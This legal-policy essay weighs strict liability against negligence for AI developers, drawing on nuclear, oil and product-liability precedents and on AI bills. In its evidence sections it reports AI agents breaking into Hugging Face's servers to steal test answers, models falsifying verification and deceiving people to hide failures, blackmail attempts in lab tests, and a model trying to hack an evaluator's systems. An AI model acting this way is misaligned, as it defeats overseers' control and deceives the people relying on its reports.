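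None of these four scholars proposes strict liability for every AI harm. Henson expressly limits it to some uses of AI, and to injuries to people, land or personal property. This answers the objection that no single rule could suit all of AI because, as Henderson (2026) points out in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Henderson's other argument is harder to answer. If an AI activity could cause a catastrophe, he would have legislators write a law for that field instead of having judges stretch a general category. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also want different rules for different AI harms, though by Ramakrishnan's account strict liability is one of the rules they would use.

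Ramakrishnan thinks that narrowing the activity to models with abnormally dangerous capabilities creates a new problem, because courts would have to decide which capabilities qualify. He accepts that designing new pathogens without human help does and that sending emails very efficiently does not. But he sees no natural boundary between a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. They differ in how much harm one should expect from releasing each model, and so in how strong a reason the developer needs to release it. A court that weighs the expected harm against the developer's reasons is already doing negligence analysis, and he would rather it did so openly.

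A claimant's lawyer could reasonably answer that every abnormally dangerous activity differs only by degree from a harmless one. The Washington court that imposed strict liability for a runaway gasoline trailer did not have to set a minimum number of gallons, even though nearly every car on that highway was also carrying gasoline. Judges can draw such lines case by case, but that is little help to a company deciding which model to release next year. Lord Goff left the job to Parliament because of this kind of uncertainty.

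### How significant the risk is

Hugging Face would have trouble meeting the test because the newest Restatement refers to a risk of physical harm, and Hugging Face lost data, time and money. Porcaro admits that this is an obstacle, since courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the danger of injury and property damage. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially to cyberattacks with physical effects. Hugging Face could argue that a model able to break into its servers could also break into a power company's, so the activity carries a risk of physical harm even though this accident hurt nobody. Ramakrishnan's example of a dangerous capability is the ability to carry out an attack on infrastructure that causes thousands of deaths.

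Weil thinks the main question is the size of the risk. In a comment replying to Abungu and his co-author, he quoted his 2024 paper, now forthcoming as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. He wrote there that courts should recognize training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous if they are persuaded that it poses a significant risk of human extinction. He called this "entirely consistent with the doctrinal rationale" for the category. So he thinks judges are free to extend the category, though he doubts they will do so by default. He has continued to look to the courts since. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on "the doctrinal and normative case for strict liability".

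Abungu thinks that to persuade a judge the risk is large enough, an advocate must show that it is "super high" and could be very consequential. The Restatements require less, because a small chance of an enormous harm can qualify. The judge must still be convinced that the small chance exists, and the available evidence varies widely in quality.

Warnings from prominent people are probably the weakest evidence of abnormal danger. Henson cites Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk on the threat to humanity, but the defense can call serious experts who disagree. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", without drastic policy interventions. A judge who hears both sides will not find the danger obvious. Forecasts of AI's abilities don't settle the matter either. Ramakrishnan notes that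 some leading researchers and executives expect AI agents to surpass every human at nearly everything within the decade. They may be right, but a court would need a prediction about the injuries AI will cause.

The developers' own statements are more useful to a claimant. Desai points to the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, which has many pages on the extraordinary risks that its frontier models could pose. A company that has warned its investors about a danger would struggle to argue in court that nobody could foresee it. Its lawyers would reply that companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so listing a risk does not show that it is likely.

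More specific admissions should count for more. For a report in May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked developers how their models misbehave. In answers quoted by Ramakrishnan, developers reported that models got around constraints, falsified verification and deceived people to hide a failure to finish a task. These answers describe what models have actually done, but they don't show that anyone was hurt. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, so courts may not get many more such admissions.

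Laboratory tests have produced more alarming behavior, including attempts at blackmail and murder in made-up scenarios. Researchers dispute what these experiments mean. A scenario written to tempt a model can show that it is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it would in ordinary use. An unplanned case is more convincing. Porcaro mentions that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a model taking an unsolvable hacking test had tried to break into the Institute's own evaluation systems to find the answers.

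The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence than any of this because it happened outside the laboratory and harmed an outsider. It shows that a leading developer can lose control of models it is testing and that the models can then break into other companies' systems. It is much weaker evidence that models could cause a catastrophe. The models stole the answers to a test, which is far less serious than killing people. They were hacking because OpenAI had given them a hacking test and lifted their restrictions, and they entered some of the accounts with credentials that were already public.

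It is also unclear whether the breach was a near miss. Porcaro finds it easy to imagine an agent hitting a more sensitive target or taking more sensitive data. But to call it a near miss, a court would need some idea of what these agents would have done inside a hospital's network and whether the hospital could have stopped them, and one accident at an AI company isn't enough to show that.

### Whether care removes the risk

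Most claimants lose on this point, and the Hugging Face facts would not help. OpenAI could have cut off the agents' internet access in May or stopped the evaluation on June 27. If ordinary precautions would have prevented the accident, most of the courts in Boston's survey would have told Hugging Face to sue for negligence.

OpenAI's best argument against strict liability is that careful developers can keep a model contained, but this comes close to admitting fault. Its lawyers could make the argument in general terms, without conceding that OpenAI was careless. Even if OpenAI lost this case as a result, the argument would protect the whole industry from strict liability in later ones.

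Porcaro calls the breach "a perfect example" of an ultrahazardous activity, but he describes it as the testing of an advanced model with few safeguards, which sounds like negligence. His better argument is that guardrails will always be imperfect, because a language model is a complex system that accepts almost any input and does not always respond in the same way, and because the field is changing fast. Weil makes a similar claim more cautiously, writing that reasonable care "may be insufficient" to bring the risk of catastrophic misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) below the legal threshold. Practicing lawyers have started to consider this too. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

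Henson argues that AI is abnormally dangerous because its creators do not know precisely what it is doing or how it reaches its conclusions, so nobody can say which precautions would work. She compares this with the early days of nuclear power, whose builders also acknowledged a capacity for harm that they did not fully understand. Her argument fits the 1977 factors better than the 2010 test, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. If AI's harms are as unpredictable as Henson says, a developer could reply that the harm in a particular case was not foreseeable. She could answer that a developer can foresee that something will go badly wrong without knowing what, and published risk reports would support her.

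The 2010 test asks what risk remains when everyone takes reasonable care, so Hugging Face would need to show that careful developers lose control of their models too. The landowners in the Pennsylvania fracking case lost on this point. Hugging Face might cite the June 27 alert, when OpenAI's monitoring tool worked and its staff responded and found out what the agents were doing, but then made the wrong decision. It could argue that if one of the best-funded developers in the world can do that, such mistakes are part of the activity and no standard of care will eliminate them. The argument has some appeal, but OpenAI's mistake does not by itself show that the risk remains when developers take reasonable care. The British test might have helped Hugging Face, but Porcaro describes only an attempted breach, which if anything helps the defense.

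The defense can also point to precautions that developers already take. In a February 2026 risk report that Ramakrishnan quotes, Anthropic said it was not using the kinds of very long or real-world training tasks that could plausibly teach a model to seek power. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it added safeguards that send questions on some topics to a less capable model. These measures show that developers can reduce the risk, but the court must decide how much risk remains, and nobody has measured that. It would therefore be premature for judges to treat the measures as proof that care works, though they might, since they have treated safety rules for hazardous waste that way.

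A separate argument for strict liability is that fault can be hard to prove. Porcaro worries that negligence could force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan takes the problem seriously but would solve it within negligence law, by letting the jury infer from a model's clear malfunction, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. Abungu and his co-author prefer a bolder version, which would make the developer prove that it was careful. If Boston is right that courts turn to strict liability when nobody can prove negligence, Ramakrishnan's proposal would remove one of their reasons for doing so. Hugging Face would hardly need that inference, since OpenAI has published the dates of its own warnings.

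### Whether the activity is common

Weil finds the common usage factor easy to apply. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing resources, so he considers it "clearly" not a common activity, at least with current technology. Ramakrishnan doubts that it will stay uncommon. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model, and that open-source models from China would do so within a year and a half. As more developers build such models, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon.

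Under the newest Restatement, releasing a popular chatbot could count as a common activity even if only a few companies can train one, because the chatbot reaches homes and offices much as a gas company's pipes do.

Hugging Face could avoid this problem by keeping to its narrow description, since very few companies test unreleased frontier models for hacking ability with the restrictions lifted, and the public has no part in it. Desai instead suggests that lawyers could make a strong case against "rogue AI" because it is not available to most people. That looks like the mistake in the gasoline-tank case again, because the company's activity is training, testing or releasing a model, and "rogue AI" describes the loss of control that sometimes results.

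Henson would drop the common usage factor for AI, along with the one about whether the activity suits its location. Her own example shows why, since she describes the health-care tool as widely used, which would probably defeat the claim under the 2010 test. Shavell thinks the law should not limit strict liability to uncommon activities of any kind. A court that still follows the 1977 list could largely achieve this by giving the common usage factor little weight, but one that has adopted the 2010 test would have to depart from it.

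The timing problem is odd for AI because the claim of abnormal danger is strongest for models that only their developer uses, and outsiders know the least about those models.

### When someone else misuses the model

OpenAI was running the models itself when they broke into Hugging Face. Many of the harms people worry about would involve a customer or a thief using the model instead. Porcaro notes that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to try to compromise American government systems.

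The case law here favors developers. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them, as in the Oregon handgun case. Ramakrishnan notes that the newest Restatement applies the same rule to gun sales. Ramakrishnan also cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), a North Carolina decision that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when another person uses it to commit a crime.

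Ramakrishnan supports these precedents with hypothetical cases. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a complete beginner learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet and steal the funds. In another, a university obtains a copy of a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks almost no court would make the original developer pay in either case unless it had done something wrong, and he is surely right. He compares the developer to a company that makes a sound component that someone else builds into a defective product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court doubted that such a company could insure itself against all the products that might contain its part.

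These examples count against strict liability for every kind of misuse. A supporter of a narrower rule could accept both results and still want the developer to pay when a model designs a pathogen for a terrorist. The gun cases would be an obstacle to that rule, but the comparison with a gun seller is weaker than it looks. A gun dealer loses control of the gun at the sale, whereas a company that offers a model over the internet runs it on its own or rented computers to answer each request, and can monitor the customer's use and cut off access. The company is more like someone who does blasting at customers' request than someone who sells them dynamite. Porcaro's proposal to make the host and the user jointly liable would suit that arrangement.

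This argument doesn't work for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run and alter the model, and cannot take it back. That developer does resemble the gun seller. If courts followed this reasoning, they could hold a company strictly liable for misuse of a model it still controls, but not for misuse of an equally dangerous one whose weights it has published. Developers who want to avoid strict liability would then have a reason to give up control, which supporters of strict liability don't want.

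A developer could still be liable for negligence if it released a model carelessly or failed to protect the weights from thieves. Ramakrishnan thinks the flexibility of negligence law is the main reason to prefer it. He expects that publishing even a model with strong hacking abilities will sometimes be right, because it may help defenders more than attackers, and he wants a rule that can take this into account.

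He also points out that the doctrinal obstacles bind only courts. A legislature could declare certain capabilities abnormally dangerous, regardless of how common they are or who misuses them. Porcaro thinks the idea might suit state legislatures. By October 2026, Weil had also proposed three changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). The same month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But experts warned that existing US law might not cover rogue agents at all, and Congress was already drafting bills.

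## What evidence has moved legislatures to impose strict liability

The doctrines that limit judges do not bind legislators. If the argument about new harms is right, legislators will still wait for strong proof of danger before imposing strict liability. The most obvious proof is a disaster, and several well-known statutes did follow one. A few others were passed before any comparable accident, and they test the argument better.

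### Oil, toxic waste and thalidomide

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 with no votes against it. Under the Act, the owner or operator of a leaking ship or oil facility must pay for the cleanup and for many other losses, such as fishermen's lost earnings, even if nobody was careless. In return, the Act capped the industry's liability, originally at $1,200 per gross ton for a large tanker. The cap does not apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill.

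Congress had accepted strict liability for oil spills long before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. In 1970, after the wreck of the Torrey Canyon off Cornwall and a well blowout near Santa Barbara, it made polluters pay the government's cleanup costs without proof of fault. In 1973, the law that authorized the Trans-Alaska pipeline went further, making tanker owners and an industry fund strictly liable for up to $100 million per spill of the pipeline's oil. The pipeline did not open until 1977, so Congress adopted this rule before any tanker had loaded there. In exchange, the oil companies were freed from most of the environmental litigation that had been holding up construction. The Exxon Valdez spill persuaded Congress, within seventeen months, to raise the limits and write one rule for the whole country, which it had been failing to do since the 1970s.

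Toxic waste law is a clearer case of legislation that followed a disaster. In the 1940s and early 1950s, the Hooker Chemical company buried roughly 20,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. A school and several hundred houses were later built around the site, known as Love Canal. By 1978 chemicals were seeping into basements, and both the state and President Carter declared emergencies. The evidence that the chemicals had made residents ill was much weaker. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency released a small study reporting chromosome damage in some residents, and Carter declared a second emergency within days. Other scientists criticized the study for lacking a proper control group.

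In December 1980, Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund). It can require the owner of a contaminated site and the companies that sent waste there to pay for the cleanup, even if they took reasonable care and broke no law at the time. In a late compromise, legislators removed the words "strict liability" from the bill and referred instead to the standard in existing water-pollution law, which courts had read as strict. Industry also won an exclusion for petroleum, and Congress dropped a proposal to give injured people a federal right to sue. The Act therefore imposes strict liability for cleaning up polluted land, where the evidence was plain, but sick residents have to rely on state tort law.

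The European rule on defective products took far longer. Doctors prescribed thalidomide, a sedative, to pregnant women in the late 1950s, and some 10,000 babies were born with severe defects before its makers withdrew it in 1961. Twenty-four years later, on July 25, 1985, the Council of the European Communities adopted the product liability directive, which required every member state to hold producers strictly liable for injuries from defective products.

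By then legislators had several expert reports, including *Liability for Defective Products* (1977) by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, Britain's official law reform bodies. The experts did not claim that products in general were extremely dangerous. David Ennals, the British social services secretary, explained the reasoning to the House of Commons (Hansard, *Civil Liability And Personal Injury Compensation*, 1978). Like Justice Traynor in the exploding-bottle case, he thought producers should bear the cost because they can spread it, and he said that thalidomide "makes the case for that very strongly". He added that the total cost would be small because the change would help only a narrow class of injured people. This supports Simons's suspicion that strict liability is easiest to accept when it is cheap.

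Manufacturers expected strict liability to be expensive. An opposition spokesman in the same debate had heard that the food and drink industry's insurance could cost seven times as much. Another minister, in an answer recorded in Hansard (1978), acknowledged industry's fears for competitiveness, new products and small firms. The final directive gave manufacturers considerable protection. Member states could cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at 70 million European currency units or more. A producer could also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state chose to remove this defense. The Pearson Commission, a British inquiry prompted by thalidomide, had warned that such a defense could leave the victims of a similar disaster without compensation.

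### Reactors and satellites

The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957, before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant had started up. Congress had no accident to examine, but it had an estimate of what one might do. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, had published that estimate in March in a study known as WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed that a large reactor stood about thirty miles from a city of a million people and that half of the radioactive material in its core escaped.

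They estimated that, in the worst case, 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured, and property damage would reach $7 billion. They thought such a release extremely unlikely but could not say how unlikely. The specialists they consulted gave yearly odds for any one reactor ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, a 10,000-fold difference.

According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, power companies cited the study's alarming numbers to explain why insurance made nuclear plants too expensive to build. Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of large corporations, reports that General Electric threatened to leave the nuclear business and stop work on its Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress limited its liability. The study did not start the campaign for a limit, since Congress had already held hearings on the subject in 1956, but it must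 have helped.

Congress capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, with the government covering most of it. That was 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case, not counting deaths. The limit has since risen to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). In a 2018 briefing, the Service called the limits crucial to establishing the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now oversees the plants, likewise credits the cap with encouraging private investment (*Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*).

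Price-Anderson is only partly an example of strict liability, though people often cite it as one. The 1957 Act paid for "public liability", which the NRC defines as "any legal liability" resulting from a nuclear incident, but it did not make anyone strictly liable. State law decided whether anyone was liable, so in some states a victim might have had to prove negligence against a company that had better records and experts than any outsider.

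In 1966 Congress removed the need to prove fault, but only for the worst nuclear accidents. The regulator can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" if it finds that a plant has released a substantial amount of radiation beyond its boundary and caused substantial damage there. The companies' insurance and indemnity contracts then require them to give up several defenses, including any argument that they were not at fault. Victims must still prove that the radiation caused their injuries, and the cap on liability still applies. The regulator has never made such a declaration. It decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor core melted, did not qualify because too little radiation had escaped.

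State law still governs any lesser accident, except where it conflicts with the federal scheme. Several federal appeals courts have held that a plant breached no duty if it kept its releases within federal radiation limits, which makes these claims look much more like negligence claims. US nuclear law therefore imposes strict liability for a catastrophe, which has never happened, but often not for smaller accidents. The 1966 rule is still a good counterexample to the argument about new harms, because no American reactor accident had seriously injured the public by then. The worst had killed three operators of a small Army reactor in Idaho in 1961.

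European governments wrote a plainer rule in the Paris Convention of 1960, which makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault, up to a limit. But its negotiators had a real accident to consider. In October 1957 a British reactor at Windscale caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over farmland, and the authorities poured away milk from the surrounding farms. The accident was serious, but far less severe than the hypothetical catastrophe in WASH-740.

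The Space Liability Convention, which opened for signature on March 29, 1972, is the clearest case of a rule that came before the harm. A country that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" if it causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. For damage in space, such as a collision between two satellites, the launching country pays only if it was at fault. The treaty sets no cap on liability. The negotiators knew that debris sometimes came down, because a piece of a Soviet spacecraft had landed in a street in Manitowoc, Wisconsin, in 1962 without hurting anyone. The treaty's preamble contains no estimate of the danger and states only that damage may sometimes occur despite precautions.

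Governments may have agreed so readily to strict liability for damage on the ground because a victim in one country had little hope of proving that engineers in another had been careless with a secret satellite. The convention is weaker evidence about domestic legislation because it binds governments, so no company had to accept unlimited liability under it, and because the launching countries could also be victims. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union settled for half that in 1981.

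### What Britain declined to do

Each of these laws covers a single kind of risk. Britain twice considered a general rule for dangerous activities, much like the one in the American Restatements, but Parliament has never enacted one.

The first attempt was the Law Commission's report on dangerous things and activities. The Attorney General told the Commons in October 1970 that the government had just received it (Hansard, 1970). The Commission called the reservoir rule and related law "complex, uncertain and inconsistent in principle", a description Lord Bingham quotes in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). But it had "serious misgivings" about replacing them with strict liability for anything "especially dangerous" or "ultra-hazardous", because it expected such a test to be uncertain and hard to apply. It would not recommend a statute on that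 basis, and Parliament did not pass one.

Lord Goff relied on the Law Commission's report in the House of Lords' *Cambridge Water Company* judgment. He reasoned that if the Commission was unwilling to propose a general test for Parliament to enact, judges should be even more reluctant to invent one. By then Parliament had left the matter alone for more than twenty years.

The Pearson Commission was more ambitious. The government announced it in December 1972 and told it to keep "the cost and other implications" in mind (Hansard, 1972). Its sixteen members reported in March 1978 and made 188 recommendations. In *The Pearson Report*, the law professor Veitch lists the injuries for which they wanted strict liability: those from products, rail transport, vaccines, medical research on volunteers, and "things and operations involving exceptional risks".

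The last of these answered the Law Commission's objection. Ministers would have published a list of what counted as dangerous, so judges would not have had to decide. The list could have included activities so hazardous that they need constant skilled supervision, and things that are normally safe but would cause many casualties if they failed, such as dams and stadiums. Someone proposing an entry would not have needed a record of accidents. Of the proposals discussed here, this is the closest to what supporters of strict liability for AI would want, which is a standing procedure for adding new risks as they appear.

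In December 1983 the Lord Chancellor told Parliament that the recommendations on exceptional risks were still "under consideration" (Hansard, 1983), and Parliament never enacted them. He said the same about product liability, which became law in Britain in 1987 because the European directive required it. By then the government had rejected strict liability for vaccine damage, although it had already set up a scheme that paid £10,000 to each severely damaged person.

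Major disasters did not lead Britain to adopt a general rule of strict liability. In 1966 a heap of mining waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. In 1974, while the Pearson Commission was at work, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28. Perhaps a general rule is harder to pass because it threatens many industries at once and offers them nothing in return. Veitch gives another reason for caution. American insurers had recently raised some product liability premiums by as much as 1,500%, and 42 states were considering statutes intended to hold premiums down.

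### Whether an accident is needed

| Rule | What lawmakers had in front of them | How strict it is | What industry received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957, amended 1966 | Official worst-case estimate | Strict only for the worst accidents | Cap and government backing |
| Space Liability Convention, 1972 | Harmless falls of debris | Strict for damage on the ground | Nothing directly, since governments pay |
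| Trans-Alaska pipeline law, 1973 | Oil spills elsewhere | Strict | Cap and permission to build |
| Pearson's list of exceptional risks, 1978 | Commission report, with Aberfan and Flixborough in memory | Would have been strict | Never enacted |
| CERCLA, 1980 | Love Canal | Strict for cleanup, silent on personal injury | Petroleum exclusion, no federal injury suits |
| European product directive, 1985 | Thalidomide and law reform reports | Strict once the victim proves a defect | Defense for undiscoverable defects, optional cap |
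| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Exxon Valdez | Strict | Cap |

Legislators imposed strict liability for satellites, the worst reactor accidents and Alaskan oil without first seeing a catastrophe. Severe harm hasn't always been enough to make them do so, either. Ennals told the Commons in 1978 that road accidents in Britain killed about 7,000 people a year and injured 290,000, and that only a quarter of the victims recovered damages. Those figures are strong evidence that driving is dangerous, yet drivers in Britain are still liable only for negligence. The Pearson Commission preferred to help these victims through social security, but neither that plan nor any other no-fault scheme for road injuries had become law by 1983, according to Hansard.

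These seven rules are a small sample, and a biased one, because they are famous and bills that fail in committee leave few records. The sample can show that legislators don't need an accident to act, but not how often they act without one.

An official estimate of possible harm can move a legislature to act before any accident happens. In 1957, WASH-740 described a disaster that nobody had seen, and experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. Congress acted on the size of the possible loss. This weakens Abungu and his co-author's claim that experts must agree first, at least for legislatures, although the experts did agree on what was inside a reactor core and what it would do to people downwind. The reports behind the product directive show a different kind of agreement, among lawyers who thought producers should bear the loss, whatever the size of the danger.

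Still, none of these cases shows that an estimate alone can move a legislature to impose strict liability. The 1957 estimate helped companies that wanted a law, and that year they got a cap on their liability and public money. Strict liability came nine years later, in a limited form. The pipeline companies also had something to gain from a statute. Where industry was hostile and had nothing to gain, as with the product directive, it took a disaster and about two decades for legislators to act. Superfund passed much faster, but only after the chemical industry had won concessions.

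Legislatures sometimes impose strict liability for reasons that have little to do with danger. Parliament made British water companies strictly liable for burst mains, and the provision, now in the Water Industry Act 1991, covers an escape of water "however caused". Lord Hoffmann, in the House of Lords judgment about the leaking pipe, explains that the provision is meant to avoid arguments over which insurer should pay. Gas suppliers cannot claim under it and have to insure themselves. Under a much older British law, railways paid for crops set on fire by sparks from their engines, at first up to £100. In both cases the losses were frequent, modest and easy to trace to one company, and it was simpler to settle in advance who would pay.

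For AI, an official estimate is probably the most promising substitute for a disaster, but it would be harder to produce than WASH-740. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to nuclear and environmental law for ideas that could apply to AI, including strict liability and shared compensation funds. She notes that the likelihood, causes and timing of catastrophic AI harm all remain contested, whereas the scientists of 1957 disagreed mainly about likelihood. Someone estimating the harm from a pathogen that a model helped to design could draw on epidemiology, and might produce a number that legislators would take seriously. They would have much less to draw on in estimating the harm from a model that escapes its developer's control, since the Hugging Face breach is only one mild example.

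Supporters also can't easily repeat the nuclear bargain, which was possible because General Electric could threaten to stop building reactors unless Congress limited its liability. Frontier AI developers have kept building and selling more capable models without such a limit, so they have little reason to accept strict liability in exchange for one. That could change if a court held one developer strictly liable for a large loss, or if insurers stopped covering that kind of loss. Other developers might then ask Congress for a statute with a cap, as the nuclear industry did.

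## What AI liability bills have chosen instead of full strict liability

Few AI liability bills would make developers pay for harm no matter how careful they were. Most use a milder rule, which legislators can often defend without showing that AI is unusually dangerous.

### A fatal dinner under five rules

Suppose a man photographs some wild mushrooms and asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can eat them. The chatbot says they are a harmless species, but they are death caps, and a friend who shares the meal dies. The developer had tested the model on thousands of mushroom photographs and posted a general warning that it makes mistakes. In an ordinary negligence case, the friend's family would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have done more, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

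One option is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer must show it was careful. Abungu and his co-author prefer this rule. It helps the family if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, but they still lose if the developer's test records are convincing. Legislators who adopt it need only believe that developers have evidence that victims lack.

Ramakrishnan's proposal, the inference of fault from a malfunction, would put less of a burden on the developer. An American claimant normally has to produce some evidence of carelessness before a jury may consider the case. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, proof that the model had clearly malfunctioned would be enough. The jurors could then find the developer careless without hearing from an expert, but they wouldn't be required to find carelessness.

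He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behavior that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The second covers behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of the user or of other people. Either would cover a chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide, or that agrees with a deluded user that his family is plotting to murder him. The mushroom case is harder because misidentifying a mushroom is not a crime, and the developer would argue that it warned users not to expect a correct answer every time.

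Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), gives a simpler example. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software, because everyone knows a car should stop at a red light.

Ramakrishnan's main practical reason for the inference is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Outside testing groups depend on the developers for permission to examine the models.

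A legislature could also treat AI as a product, in which case the family would have to prove a defect instead of carelessness. Legislators could do this without deciding that chatbots are more dangerous than ordinary products.

A stricter rule would impose strict liability, but only for listed harms. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if an AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion in property damage. It covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm.

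A single death would not qualify. But the Institute would count harm over any twelve-month period as well as in a single event, so a popular chatbot that caused 100 separate deaths in a year might qualify.

The Institute's bill would classify frontier development as ultrahazardous, but only when a model causes a catastrophe. A judge would probably object that this defines the activity by the accident it led to, as the claimant did in the gasoline-tank case, but a legislature can define it that way. The bill would also keep developers who publish a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, which would remove much of the incentive to give up control of a model to escape liability.

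Under strict liability for all harm, the family would have to prove only that the chatbot's answer caused the death. They would win even if the chatbot identified mushrooms more accurately than any human expert. Legislators would need a reason to apply this rule to every use of AI. They could argue that AI in general is very dangerous, or that developers can spread losses better than victims can, as Justice Traynor argued about bottlers.

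### How design defects bring fault back

The exploding Coca-Cola bottle had a manufacturing flaw, which a claimant can show by comparing it with other bottles. But a chatbot's users all use the same model, so a claimant will usually have to argue that the design is defective.

In many states, this means proving that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Suppose bad mushroom advice kills one user a year and regulators value a life at $10 million. The developer could make the chatbot refuse all questions about wild mushrooms, but users would lose $30 million worth of useful answers, so a court would probably not call the existing design defective. Having the chatbot ask for a second photograph, of the gills and the base of the stem, might prevent half the deaths at a cost of $2 million, and a court would probably find the design defective without it.

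A design generally fails this test if the safer version would cost less than the harm it would prevent. The design is defective when *B* < (*p* − *q*)*L*, where *B* is the extra cost of the safer version, *L* is the loss from an accident, and *p* and *q* are the chances of an accident with the original and safer versions. A court would make the same comparison to decide whether the developer was negligent, as in Shavell's example of the blasting firm and its safety barrier. A developer that had already made every worthwhile improvement would owe the family nothing under either rule.

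Some states instead let the jury ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, a test that is less like negligence. The family could also argue that one lethal answer among millions of good ones is a manufacturing defect, like one defective bottle from a production line. If courts agreed, the company would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

The family would also have to show that bad advice can be a product defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict products liability, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product.

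The federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* made a similar distinction in May 2025. Megan Garcia's claims over her son's suicide included negligence, products liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge allowed the products claim to proceed only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas it expressed. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app, but advice about mushrooms might not.

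The company later settled, so no jury decided whether its chatbot was defective. By August, OpenAI faced about a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios. In one of them, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, claimed both negligence and strict products liability, so they could still win on one if a court rejected the other.

### Europe's two directives

The European Parliament endorsed strict liability for some AI before AI had caused any disaster, and two years before ChatGPT was released. On October 20, 2020, it voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose a law, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The proposal would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for harm to life, health or property, according to *Regulating high-risk AI*, a commentary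 by the law firm CMS. Operators of other AI would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. Like the Pearson Commission, Parliament wanted officials to keep a list of what counted as high-risk. Its draft capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million.

The vote shows that legislators can support strict liability without proof of catastrophe, but it committed them to very little. Parliament cannot formally propose EU legislation, so its members could vote for the idea without making any company pay.

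The European Commission chose a weaker rule than strict liability in the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022. Victims would still have had to establish fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had established fault, a court could often have presumed that the fault led to the harmful output.

The Commission had considered making victims' cases easier to prove and also imposing strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. It preferred to make proof easier first and review the need for strict liability later. Of these lawmakers, the Commission came closest to what the argument about new harms predicts, since a review makes sense only if later evidence might change the answer.

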